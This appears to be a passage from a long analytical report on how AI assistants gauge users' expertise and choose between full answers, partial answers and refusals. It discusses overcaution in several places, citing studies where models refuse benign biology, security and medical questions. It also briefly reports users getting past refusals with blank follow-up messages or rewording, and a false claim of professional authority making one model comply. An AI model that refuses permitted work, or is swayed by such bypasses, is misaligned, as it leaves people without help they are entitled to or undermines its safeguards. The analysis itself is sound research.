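Individuals who apply to OpenAI must be at least 18. Those it approves for Blue get fewer refusals on several earlier models, but the standard safeguards still apply on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic requires a paid plan, a government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of the applicant's security work. It aims to decide within two days and lets rejected applicants reapply after a week. Bug bounty hunters can use Defense Access for their own research if they follow the bounty programme's rules.

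These checks are better suited to preventing misuse than accidents. A criminal may be reluctant to hand over his passport, and if he does something wrong, the company knows whom to exclude, though OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that such measures won't prevent all misuse. But a passport doesn't show that a person knows where one company's system ends and another's begins. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid testing without the owner's permission, and Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It checks individuals' identity and asks about their work, but leaves them to make sure they have the right permission.

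Azdoufal's case shows the limits of identity checks. He could probably have passed one, but he had no reason to apply because he thought he was building a remote control. An assistant that noticed he was receiving other people's data might have helped him.

Learners without credentials lose some help. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a tier for students. Anthropic lists no required qualification for individuals who apply for Defense Access, but someone who has just started a course may have no security work to describe. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt unverified users who are analysing malware or checking whether a flaw is exploitable, tasks that many courses teach. A 16-year-old can't apply to OpenAI as an individual, even to practise on a computer at home.

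That is a real drawback, because today's learners will later be the people defending systems. But unverified users can still ask an assistant to explain how a type of flaw arises, review code they wrote themselves and help them fix it. They can also ask it to read a bounty programme's rules with them and point out what is off limits, which beginners are most likely to get wrong.

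## Judging how much the user knows

Someone asking about a weedkiller or a fuse box goes through no checks, unlike applicants to the security verification programmes, so an assistant has to estimate their competence from the conversation.

Overestimating how much a user knows can put them in danger. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations from four countries in the Global South, includes one in which ChatGPT recommended paraquat, a highly toxic weedkiller, to an untrained user. ChatGPT didn't mention the toxicity or protective equipment, both of which a trained farm worker would have known about.

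Most people who ask seem to know little about the subject. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, had GPT-4-Turbo grade the users in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. It graded 63.9% as novices in the topic they were discussing and only 6.8% as proficient or expert. It also rated, from Copilot's replies alone, what level of user they were written for. That level was higher than the user's in 57.4% of conversations and lower in 4.2%. An expert who types a short, plain question can look like a novice, so the true share of experts may be somewhat higher.

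### What technical language is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the people who ask an assistant about drug doses are trained. Of the trained people, 60% write in technical language, and so do 10% of the untrained. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a technical message comes from a trained person:

P(trained | technical) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40

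Out of 1,000 people, then, 60 trained and 90 untrained ones would send a technical message. Trained people are six times as likely to write that way, but they are so few that an assistant that assumed everyone who did so was trained would be wrong more often than right. If only 6.8% of users were trained, the share of proficient and expert users in the Copilot sample, the proportion of technical messages that came from trained people would fall from 40% to about 30%.

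In a product for hospital pharmacists, where perhaps 80% of users are trained, the same message would come from a trained person 96% of the time. The product an assistant runs in can be a better signal of what the user knows than anything the user types. The *operator*, the business or developer that builds a product on an AI model and sets its instructions, often knows who its customers are and can tell the model. But users of the same product can differ in how much they know. Students and receptionists may also use a hospital's software, and a hardware chain's chatbot serves both builders and people who have never used a drill.

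Untrained people can write technically because they copy words from a label, a forum or their lecture notes. Cao and Huang (2026) point out in *Clarify User Expertise* that anyone can paste a question full of jargon from the web without understanding it.

A mistake in the question can be more informative than its vocabulary. Household mains is alternating current, which has no positive wire, so someone who asks which wire in the ceiling is positive has probably never learned how mains wiring works. Suppose 20% of untrained people would make a mistake like that, but only 1% of trained people would. If the writer of a technical message makes one, the chance that they are trained drops from 40% to about 3%, assuming the two signals are independent.

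Mistakes in a question can also mislead an assistant about how much the user knows. The user may be translating from another language, or a nurse may accidentally type grams when she means milligrams. A question without mistakes is weak evidence that the user knows the subject, because copied questions usually have no mistakes.

### Job titles and old conversations

Models answer differently when users state a profession. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) put the same mental health cases to models from the standpoint of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient, and collected 35,055 answers. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of their answers to caregivers and patients, but in only 66% of their answers to clinicians. When clinicians asked about medication, the models gave that advice 58% of the time.

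Some of that difference is sensible, since a psychiatrist rarely needs to be told to see a psychiatrist. But an assistant usually can't check whether a user who claims to be a professional is one. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested models on risky questions about eating disorders. A false claim of professional authority made the Qwen model much more willing to comply, while Gemma still refused.

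Sincere users have little reason to lie about their jobs. The bigger danger is that their expertise is real but doesn't cover the task. The man who ate sodium bromide had studied nutrition, and Sammy Azdoufal was a software engineer when he accidentally gained access to 7,000 strangers' vacuum cleaners. A nurse who gives medicines to adults every day may not know which of those medicines would poison her cat. When a user says "I'm a nurse", the assistant should consider whether a nurse's training covers the question.

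Earlier conversation can supply useful facts, such as that the user has no voltage tester, but it has similar problems. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that remembered personal details can make a model misread a harmful request as legitimate, because the model interprets the request in context. Six months of messages about renovating a house might make a user seem experienced when the assistant did most of the thinking. The person typing may also have changed, as when Sam Nelson's friend used his ChatGPT account.

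### Guessing from wording and typing

In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) tried to infer expertise from how people type as well as what they write. They recruited 40 students of chemistry, computer science and business, and gave each of them a research task in all three subjects, so everyone also worked outside their own field. Before sending each question to the chatbot, the students rated their knowledge of it from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). The study collected 1,270 questions and the timing of every keystroke.

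An AI model then predicted each rating, after being given ten rated examples from the same student. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.398 points when it used both wording and typing, 0.488 with wording alone, and 0.790 with typing alone. Typing helped most where the wording was misleading. For example, one self-rated expert asked the chatbot to tell them everything about two ways of scheduling a computer's work, and the version given only the text classed the student as a novice.

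The best of the older methods was off by 1.162, which is easy to beat. About half of the questions came from self-rated novices, so a program that always answered "novice" would have been off by only about 0.95.

Ordinary users' knowledge would be harder to judge. The students couldn't copy and paste, so they couldn't paste in someone else's jargon. The predictions were also worse when the ten examples came from other students, and an assistant meeting a new user likewise has no earlier examples from that person. The students' own ratings rose during a task as they learned and fell when they met something unfamiliar, so even a correct estimate can soon be out of date.

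A follow-up with 16 of the students suggests that this effort may be unnecessary. They rated ordinary answers 3.59 out of 5 for satisfaction, answers tailored to their predicted level 3.98, and answers tailored to the level they stated themselves 4.01. The difference between the two tailored versions was not statistically significant, so asking for a number worked about as well as logging keystrokes. Asking is also less intrusive, since typing patterns can help identify a person. Those patterns also reflect tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment as well as knowledge.

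### When a model has the facts but doesn't use them

Accurate information about the user doesn't help if the model ignores it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* tested 18 models for this with U-SafeBench, a benchmark that includes 157 user profiles. In 1,507 of the benchmark's cases, the model received a profile and a request that was harmless for most people but dangerous for that user, such as a pregnant user's order for beer. The models refused 18.6% of these requests on average. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%.

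The researchers then had the model first list what it should avoid doing for the user, and then write its answer with that list in view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 83.5%, and it also fulfilled harmless requests slightly more often. The average for the 15 models tested with this method rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

These models are old, and the profiles describe illnesses and criminal records rather than skills. The scoring also counted only refusals as safe, so a model that answered and warned the user about her condition would have failed, though that is often the better response. But the two-step method could easily be adapted to users' skill by having the model list what might go wrong for a beginner before it drafts an answer.

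A newer experiment found a related problem: models were less cautious about harmful requests that contained a lot of specific context, even though they still recognised the risk. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, gave 25 models pairs of harmful requests with the same aim, one abstract and one more specific. They tested separately whether each model understood the aim, and compared its answers only when it had understood both versions. Across 2,335 such pairs, specific context lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points and the average safety score by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 4.

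The drop in refusals is the better supported of the two results. AI graders scored the answers. In a check on 400 deliberately difficult records, they matched the human verdict 77% of the time on refusals but only 40% on the exact safety score. Some models, including DeepSeek's, hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the 766 pairs in which the model had understood every part of both requests, the effects shrank and became inconclusive.

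### The novice who explains everything

The requests in that experiment were harmful by design, so it is unclear how far the result applies to sincere users. If it does, a conscientious beginner is at a disadvantage. Suppose a man has read that chatbots answer better when given more context. He writes three paragraphs about the heater he wants to install in his garage, including its make and power rating, the cable length, the age of the house and the date his in-laws arrive.

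These details may all be true, and some are useful, but they don't show that he can tell whether a cable is live. His message now makes it seem that the job is already under way, so a model that would have answered a vague question with a warning may go straight to the task. In the experiment, answers to the specific requests contained fewer statements about safety limits and more task-oriented language, and were about 22 words longer.

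His message can also seem complete because it is long, but he has listed only what he thinks is important. The assistant should use his details to look for hazards, such as a powerful heater on an old circuit, without treating them as evidence of skill. It should then ask about anything he left out that a competent person would have mentioned.

### Too much for beginners, too basic for experts

After an assistant correctly estimates a user's level, it still has to write for that level. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated users in *KNOWSIM*. They broke each topic into small concepts and mapped which ones depend on which. A simulated user could make real progress on a concept only if the assistant explained it properly and the user already understood the concepts it depended on. Too much material at once slowed learning.

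Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, explained maths problems and specialist questions to these users. Of the explanations given to novices, 65% were wasted, 37% because the groundwork was missing and 28% because there was too much at once. For advanced users, 89% of the explanations covered something the user already knew. DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most but was among the models that overloaded them most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with advanced users.

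Those percentages depend heavily on the rules of the simulation. Lee and colleagues compared the simulation with 705 sessions involving real people. Where people clearly favoured one assistant over another, the simulation's ranking matched theirs about three-quarters of the time. This is decent evidence for the simulation's rankings, but weaker evidence for a specific figure like 65%. Even so, only 11% of the explanations helped a simulated novice make progress, so a novice may miss a warning in the sixth paragraph of a long answer.

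Users' ratings are a poor way to detect whether an assistant has misjudged how much they know. In the maths sessions, real participants were tested before and after, and they tended to give higher ratings to sessions in which they learned less (a correlation of −0.27). Palta and colleagues found that Copilot users at every level were generally more satisfied with replies written at a proficient or expert level. A company that trains its assistant to win high ratings may therefore be teaching it to give beginners replies they can't follow.

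### Asking instead of guessing

Cao and Huang built a system, PASSING, that asks the user a question or two before it answers. They tested it with ten graduate students, who played people at five levels of expertise while discussing questions from academic and school science tests. An older method that asked no questions identified the person's level correctly 16% to 20% of the time. PASSING was right 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and the set of test questions. Across the whole study, it averaged 1.2 rounds of questions.

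The gap is less impressive than it looks. The researchers assigned the levels, so the wording of a test question gave no clue to the level, and chance alone would give 20%. The graduate students playing each level also worked from a guide to how people at that level think and a list of what they should know, and real beginners are less consistent than students playing them.

A separate test without role-playing gives better evidence against guessing how much the user knows. Cao and Huang had GPT-4o judge the user's level five times from each question, and its judgments often conflicted. Their agreement was 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

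Asking users how much they know is unreliable when they overrate themselves. In the *ExPerT* study, self-ratings tracked knowledge on average. Self-rated novices scored between 5.1 and 5.8 out of 9 on a quiz, depending on the subject, while those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7. But those students had nothing to gain by exaggerating, and even when self-ratings are accurate on average, an assistant that relies on them can still misjudge a user who is confident and wrong.

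An assistant can get round this by asking a question about the task that has wrong answers, such as "How will you check that the wire is dead?", instead of "Are you confident with electrics?" In the invented example, suppose 90% of trained people and 20% of untrained people would answer a question like that well. A good answer would raise the chance that the technical writer is trained from 40% to 75%, and a poor one would lower it to about 8%.

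A user's answers to questions about method can also mislead. A yes-or-no question invites a yes, and a question that names the right tool gives the answer away. The user can also look up the answer, but this matters less if he is sincere, because someone who has just looked up how to check a wire now knows that he has to check it. An assistant can also ask about method without asking about motive. In its published rules, OpenAI tells its models not to ask about motive in order to decide whether to refuse.

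### Language, schooling and privacy

An assistant that tries to judge a user's skill can easily end up judging their class or nationality instead. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions with a short biography of the user attached. On a test of common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions from foreign users with little education, against 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers also found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

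The biographies were close to caricature, which may have exaggerated the effect, and all three models are long out of date. But more recent evidence points the same way. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on writing tasks. The least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) found that answers got worse still when the model had information that the user was not a native speaker.

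Fluency in English is weak evidence of skill. An electrician who trained in Warsaw may write poor English and know far more about wiring than a native speaker.

An assistant can limit the harm from wrong guesses about how much a user knows by using those guesses only to add help. If it suspects that someone is a beginner, it can explain a term or add a warning, and an expert mistaken for a beginner will lose only a few seconds. It shouldn't give anyone a less accurate answer, or hold back information it would give to others, because of how they write. If a task is dangerous enough that users' competence should affect how much the assistant tells them, the assistant should ask everyone the same question about their competence.

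The privacy objection has a similar answer. Kempermann and colleagues found that advice can look safe in general and still be unsafe for a particular person, but an assistant doesn't need a full profile to judge someone's competence at one task. It may be enough to know whether the user has done the job before and what equipment he has. He can explain both in a sentence, and the assistant doesn't need to remember them next month.

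### One answer in layers

An assistant can often avoid having to judge how much the user knows by writing its answer in layers. It starts with what everybody needs, in plain words, and puts the more technical material afterwards for people who can use it.

Suppose a tenant asks why a circuit breaker keeps tripping. The assistant first tells him to stop resetting it, and to leave it off and call an electrician if he smells burning. It then suggests unplugging the appliances on that circuit, in case one of them is causing the problem. It discusses faults in the fixed wiring last, and begins by saying that finding one takes training and test equipment.

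An electrician can skip to the last part of the answer, and the tenant can stop after a few lines. The answer works just as well for someone who would have overstated his knowledge if asked, or whose English would have led the assistant to underestimate what he knows.

But one text can't be ideal for both readers. Cao and Huang describe novices as needing short answers without jargon, and experts as wanting dense ones that start with the conclusion and leave out the basics. An answer that tried to cover everything would have both faults that Lee and colleagues measured. The first layer therefore has to be short and the rest easy to skip. In a conversation, the assistant can also ask whether the user wants the technical part before giving it.

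A beginner can also read a layered answer to the end and try what he finds there. Layers suit questions where the technical part is useless to him but harmless, as with the tenant's breaker, as long as the last layer explains the possible faults without walking him through a repair. If the technical part could injure him, the assistant has to ask its questions before writing it.

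## Choosing between a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal

After an assistant has asked its questions, it still has to decide how much to say, usually to someone it knows little about. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them.

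Askell and colleagues give the example of a question about which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. If 1,000 people asked this, a few might want to hurt somebody, but most would probably be curious or trying to stay safe. The information is easy to find elsewhere, so an answer gives the malicious ones little extra help. They conclude that Claude can probably tell people which chemicals not to combine and why. They want it to hesitate more over a request for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home, because that is more clearly a request for something harmful.

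### One reply for everyone who sends the message

A model can't distinguish between people who send it the same text, such as the four people who asked about a painkiller. Its replies vary somewhat at random, but not according to who is asking. Choosing a reply therefore means setting a policy for everyone who sends that text. Someone writing the leaflet for a medicine packet is in a similar position, because they have to consider how many readers will misunderstand a sentence and can't correct it for those who do.

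A reply can suit the person who sent a message and still be a bad policy for everyone who might send it. If a nurse asks a one-line question about a medicine's maximum dose, the number alone would be fine. But some people who send the same question have already taken the medicine twice, and the number alone might not be enough to keep them safe.

Askell and colleagues say that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one person in a million could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking mean ill, because those people could do little damage with the help. If we imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, this approach sorts them mainly by intent. To prevent accidental harm, an assistant also has to consider what they know and what they will do after reading the reply. Any extra detail in the message changes who is likely to have sent it. If the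 message mentions a toddler and an open bottle, for example, nearly all of the likely senders need the same urgent answer.

### Counting the accidents

Answering causes fewer accidents than refusing when

(share who go ahead if answered × their risk) < (share who go ahead if refused × their risk)

Suppose 1,000 people ask how to replace a wall socket. If the assistant answers carefully and all 1,000 go ahead, at a risk of 1%, 10 have an accident. If it refuses and 700 go ahead anyway, with whatever instructions they can find, their risk might be 4%, and 28 have an accident. But if only 100 go ahead after a refusal, 4 have an accident, and refusing is safer. These figures are invented, and the real risks are probably much lower, but lowering both risks by the same proportion wouldn't change which choice leads to fewer accidents.

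The break-even point is 250 people, because 250 × 4% is also 10. With these risks, a refusal reduces the total number of accidents only if it stops more than three-quarters of the people who ask.

An answer can make a job safer for people who would do it regardless, but it can also lead people to attempt a job they would otherwise have given up on. Suppose 1,000 people ask, and 700 of them would go ahead regardless. If the answer cuts their risk of an accident from 4% to 1%, it prevents 21 accidents. The other 300 now do the job too, and 3 of them have an accident, so the answer prevents 18 accidents overall. If only 100 of the 1,000 would have gone ahead regardless, the answer prevents 3 accidents and causes 9.

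The four inputs can also affect one another. A refusal probably puts off cautious people first, so those who carry on may be more reckless than average, or more skilled. A careful answer may persuade some people not to do the job themselves. If it explains that the job requires a proper voltage tester and 300 people decide to hire an electrician, the accidents fall from 10 to 7. But a reassuring answer may make people bolder, which public health researchers call *risk compensation*, in which case 1% would be too low.

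### What the count ignores

The sum treats every accident as equal. Suppose all 28 accidents after a refusal caused only minor burns, but 2 of the 10 accidents after the detailed answer were fatal because it had encouraged some people to open the fuse box. Most people would prefer the 28 burns. An assistant can allow for this by multiplying each risk by the seriousness of the likely injury, but then it needs to know how serious the injuries would be as well as how many.

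The calculation also doesn't include who gets hurt. A user can't accept a risk on other people's behalf, so harm to others should count for more than harm to the user. An assistant may therefore have good reason to refuse even when a refusal would stop fewer than three-quarters of the people asking.

The value of the activity is a reason to answer. In the case where refusing leads to fewer accidents, it prevents 6 by stopping 900 people from replacing their sockets, 891 of whom would have done so without injury. Abandoning 150 jobs to prevent each accident may be acceptable if the activity is a party trick, but it is harder to justify if it is a repair that the household can't afford to hire someone to do. A refusal also withholds useful information from people who never intended to do the job, such as a tenant who wants to know whether his landlord did it properly.

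An injury is just as bad for the injured person whether it follows an answer or a refusal. Some people would hold the assistant partly responsible only if it had answered, and that distinction matters in many moral theories and in court. Companies are also more likely to learn about accidents that follow an answer, because the chat log may turn up in a lawsuit. If the assistant refused, the log shows only the refusal, and the company will probably never hear about the accident. Askell and colleagues try to correct for this by telling Claude that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

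### How OpenAI trains models to give partial answers

The calculation so far covers only full answers and refusals, but an assistant can also explain the danger and help with only the safe parts of a job. Older safety training gave models little incentive to do this, because it treated "I can't help with that" as a fully acceptable response to a prompt that called for a refusal.

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues described in August 2025, has two stages. In the first, the model receives a prompt and OpenAI's written policy on the subject. It reasons about the policy and chooses a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, or a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Another model filters out unsafe responses. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the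 policy without seeing it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from the scores they get. One grader gives each answer a safety score, s, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another gives it a helpfulness score, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by serving the user's wellbeing and wider goals with a good explanation or a safer alternative. Suppose a model's reward in training is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A full set of restricted instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.10. An answer that explains the hazard and suggests a safer route might score 0.6 and 1, for a much higher reward of 0.60.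 These scores are invented, but they show why the model learns to look for a useful answer that is also safe.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that the model considers whether its response would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for something illicit. Under the new policy, the model can describe in general terms how car thieves work but can't give a usable method.

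In the example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded prompt about igniting fireworks electrically from a distance. GPT-5 withheld the technical figures, pointed the user to the safety standards, the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional, and offered to draft questions for the supplier. An amateur planning a garden display would be safer with GPT-5's answer, although it addresses him as if he were running a professional show.

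The researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, and AI graders scored the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on *dual-use* prompts, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts and found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the version trained the old way more helpful 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the other.

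GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 for safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of them could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

For the safety scores, the AI graders checked whether answers broke OpenAI's policies on subjects such as crime, hate speech and private data. The human reviewers didn't see those policies and judged for themselves whether an answer could enable harm. The AI grader that rated severity didn't use the policies either. None of these ratings measures the risk of accidents. A correct and complete guide to replacing an electrical socket breaks no rule about wrongdoing, so it could get full marks for both safety and helpfulness even if the user had no experience of electrical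 work. The same training could protect beginners, but only if the safety grader's policy counted instructions beyond the user's competence as unsafe.

### Partial answers that hide what is missing

People like partial answers much better than refusals. In an experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants read a question and a reason for asking it, then rated a chatbot's response. Partial answers that gave general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Whether the reason was good or bad made almost no difference to the ratings. The nine models examined in the paper rarely gave partial answers by default.

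But Zheng and colleagues defined a partial answer as one that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no sign that the model is holding anything back. Such an answer is dangerous when the user asks about a wall socket, because they can't tell that a step is missing, though it may be a tactful response to a request for an offensive joke. If it encouraged 900 of the 1,000 people to start, and having to guess the missing step gave each a 5% risk of an accident, 45 would have accidents, many more than after a full answer or a refusal. If the assistant instead said that it was leaving out the connections because somebody had to test the wires first, perhaps only 500 would start, each with a 1% risk, and 5 would have accidents.

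*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that one interviewee, a woman who used chatbots for mental health support, preferred blunt refusals. She explained that soft ones blended into the conversation, which made it harder to work out what was going on. An assistant that gives a partial answer should therefore say what it has left out and why. Askell and colleagues similarly want Claude to be open about any part of a task that it isn't helping with.

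Later work has tried to improve refusals as well as replace them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers it to add an explanation and constructive alternatives when it does refuse. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of AI models that control robots, models acted unsafely in 18% of single-turn trials when the task had no safe alternative and in 8% when it had one. This fits the idea that a model is less likely to do something dangerous when it has a safe alternative, although controlling a robot is quite different from giving advice.

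Assistants can also give a full answer where a partial one would be better. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models, but that its answers in some harm-reduction contexts were longer and more detailed than desirable. A benchmark that counted only refusals would not have detected the excess detail.

### How often assistants refuse harmless questions

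Refusals are rare in ordinary use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that they made up less than 3% of responses in two older collections of real chats. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports that the model refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, mostly on subjects such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for the more recent Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in areas including user wellbeing.

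Outside testers have found far higher refusal rates on questions that sound dangerous. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on biology prompts, including a set its designers classed as benign. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign set and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, while Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1% of all the prompts, including the riskier ones. The benign set had only 12 prompts, each asked five times, so the percentages could easily change with different questions. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on five of eight medical benchmarks. On exam questions, the refusals clustered in basic science, such as how drugs act on receptors.

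Both sets of figures can be right, because Anthropic's tests and the outside ones measure different things. Anthropic runs separate filters for biology and cybersecurity, where it fears catastrophic misuse, and it sets them to catch too much rather than too little. On *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate software and other environments in text, Claude Opus 5 refused 64% of the items and Fable 5 refused 80%. The newer Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused about 41%. For over 99% of the refusals by Anthropic's models, the stated reason was the restriction on cyber content. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation, also reports fewer false alarms than when Fable 5 came out.

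Single words can trigger refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from an approved network-defence competition. Three models refused 12.2% of them overall, but 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. Saying that the work was authorised did not remove the effect. Such refusals are bad for sincere users who want to avoid an accident, because they often have to name the danger to ask about it. *SciHazard* (2026) includes 600 questions that test for this problem by using alarming scientific vocabulary to ask about defence, detection or emergency response.

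Models that block more toxic prompts also tend to wrongly reject more harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of 32 models that found this pattern. It also describes a method of training models to reason about such prompts that reduced over-refusal without making the models less safe, so developers can apparently weaken the link.

AI assistants mostly answer health questions. Of the 610 mental health conversations in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 10, Fable 5 refused 3, and no other model refused any. But Opus 5 mainly refused questions about psychiatric medicines and requests from clinicians about patients, and someone asking about a medicine may need an answer that day. *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* found that four chatbots, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, responded supportively to people asking how to use drugs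 more safely. Sam Nelson got a flat refusal in 2023, so practice seems to have changed. There appear to be no comparable figures for home wiring.

Anthropic sometimes passes a blocked request to an older model instead of refusing it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. Switching makes sense if the worry is that a powerful model would help a criminal too much. It does less for a well-meaning user, because the older model may be worse at spotting a hazard the user hasn't mentioned.

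### Where people go after a refusal

Critics of blanket refusals often assume that people will respond to a chatbot's refusal by asking a forum or a friend who knows no pharmacology. This is plausible, but no published study seems to have followed people after a chatbot refused their question about drugs to see whom they asked next or whether they came to harm.

The closest new evidence comes from Kireyev (November 2026), in *RAW*. Models' replies are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in each case to estimate the effect of the refusal itself. He used two large collections of real chats and looked only at prompts that a moderation filter had scored as risky. He got precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of chats. A refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another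 message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of these combinations and had no clear effect in the other six.

Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev compared near-identical prompts to account for their content, the gap shrank to 3 points, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever reply they get.

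Many users who stayed after a refusal kept trying. Among GPT-3.5 users in one collection, 41% of all follow-ups were blank, which made the model produce a new reply that often contained what it had just declined to give. Of the follow-ups with text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. A refusal prevents few accidents if users can get past it by sending a blank message. However, these were old models on research sites that attract enthusiasts and people testing the system, and a parent asking about cough syrup would probably behave differently.

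The chats also can't show what users did after they left. Some may have dropped the plan or called a pharmacist, and others may have opened a different chatbot. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026), which evaluated warnings aimed at people looking for illegal material, notes the same problem in Google's records, where someone who stops searching looks the same as someone who continues in another browser.

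Smaller studies show that people react very differently to being refused or sent elsewhere for help. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes one student who reworded a request that ChatGPT had declined and soon got a usable answer, and another who insulted it and left. Those refusals were about what the system could do, not about safety. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, told Tang and colleagues that ChatGPT had been right to send him to get help, though it had made him angry at the time. Another had mentioned to a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired. It treated this as a request for medical advice and told him to see a doctor, which he found insulting because he already knew he could.

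### Why the decisive number is hard to find

Whether a refusal is safer than a full or partial answer depends most on how many people go ahead anyway and how much risk they then run. AI companies have the conversations but can't see what users do afterwards. They could test refusals by randomly choosing which users to answer, but as Kireyev points out, they would then be deliberately answering risky requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

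Accidents are also rare, so any study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between risks of 1% and 4%, researchers would need about 420 people in each group. If the risks were 1 and 4 in 10,000, they would need more than 40,000 in each group and would have to follow up with all of them. They would also learn little about the risks of sedatives from a study of wall sockets.

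Poison centres could collect some of the missing information more easily by asking callers whether they had consulted a chatbot first and whether it had refused to help. This would show whether accidents after refusals are common enough to worry about. It would not show what share of people go ahead after a refusal, because those who give up or succeed without an accident don't call.

An assistant can often make a reasonable choice without knowing exactly how many people a refusal would stop. If a careful answer would cut the risk by three-quarters, the assistant only has to judge whether a refusal would stop more than three-quarters of the people asking. When someone has already taken a double dose or has bare wires hanging from the ceiling, a refusal stops nobody, so the assistant should tell them how to limit the harm. When someone would need the assistant's code to test a stranger's server,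 a refusal might stop nearly everyone, and the harm would fall on other people, so the assistant should decline to write the code and suggest a practice site.

The choice is much harder in a case like Bowen Wan's. If ChatGPT had declined to plan how she would come off her epilepsy medicine, she might have kept taking it until she saw her doctor or stopped overnight, which is more dangerous than reducing the dose gradually. Nobody knows how many people in her position would do each. But ChatGPT could have declined to write a schedule, warned her never to stop suddenly, and helped her describe her speech and memory problems to the doctor she was due to see on 29 January. That would have been safer whether or not she was determined to stop.

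## What AI companies' published rules tell assistants to do

An assistant's developer decides much of its behavior in advance by writing down how it should act and training it to comply. Several companies publish these documents, often called *model specs*. According to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), little independent guidance exists for writing them, so each company largely decides for itself what a careful answer to a beginner looks like.

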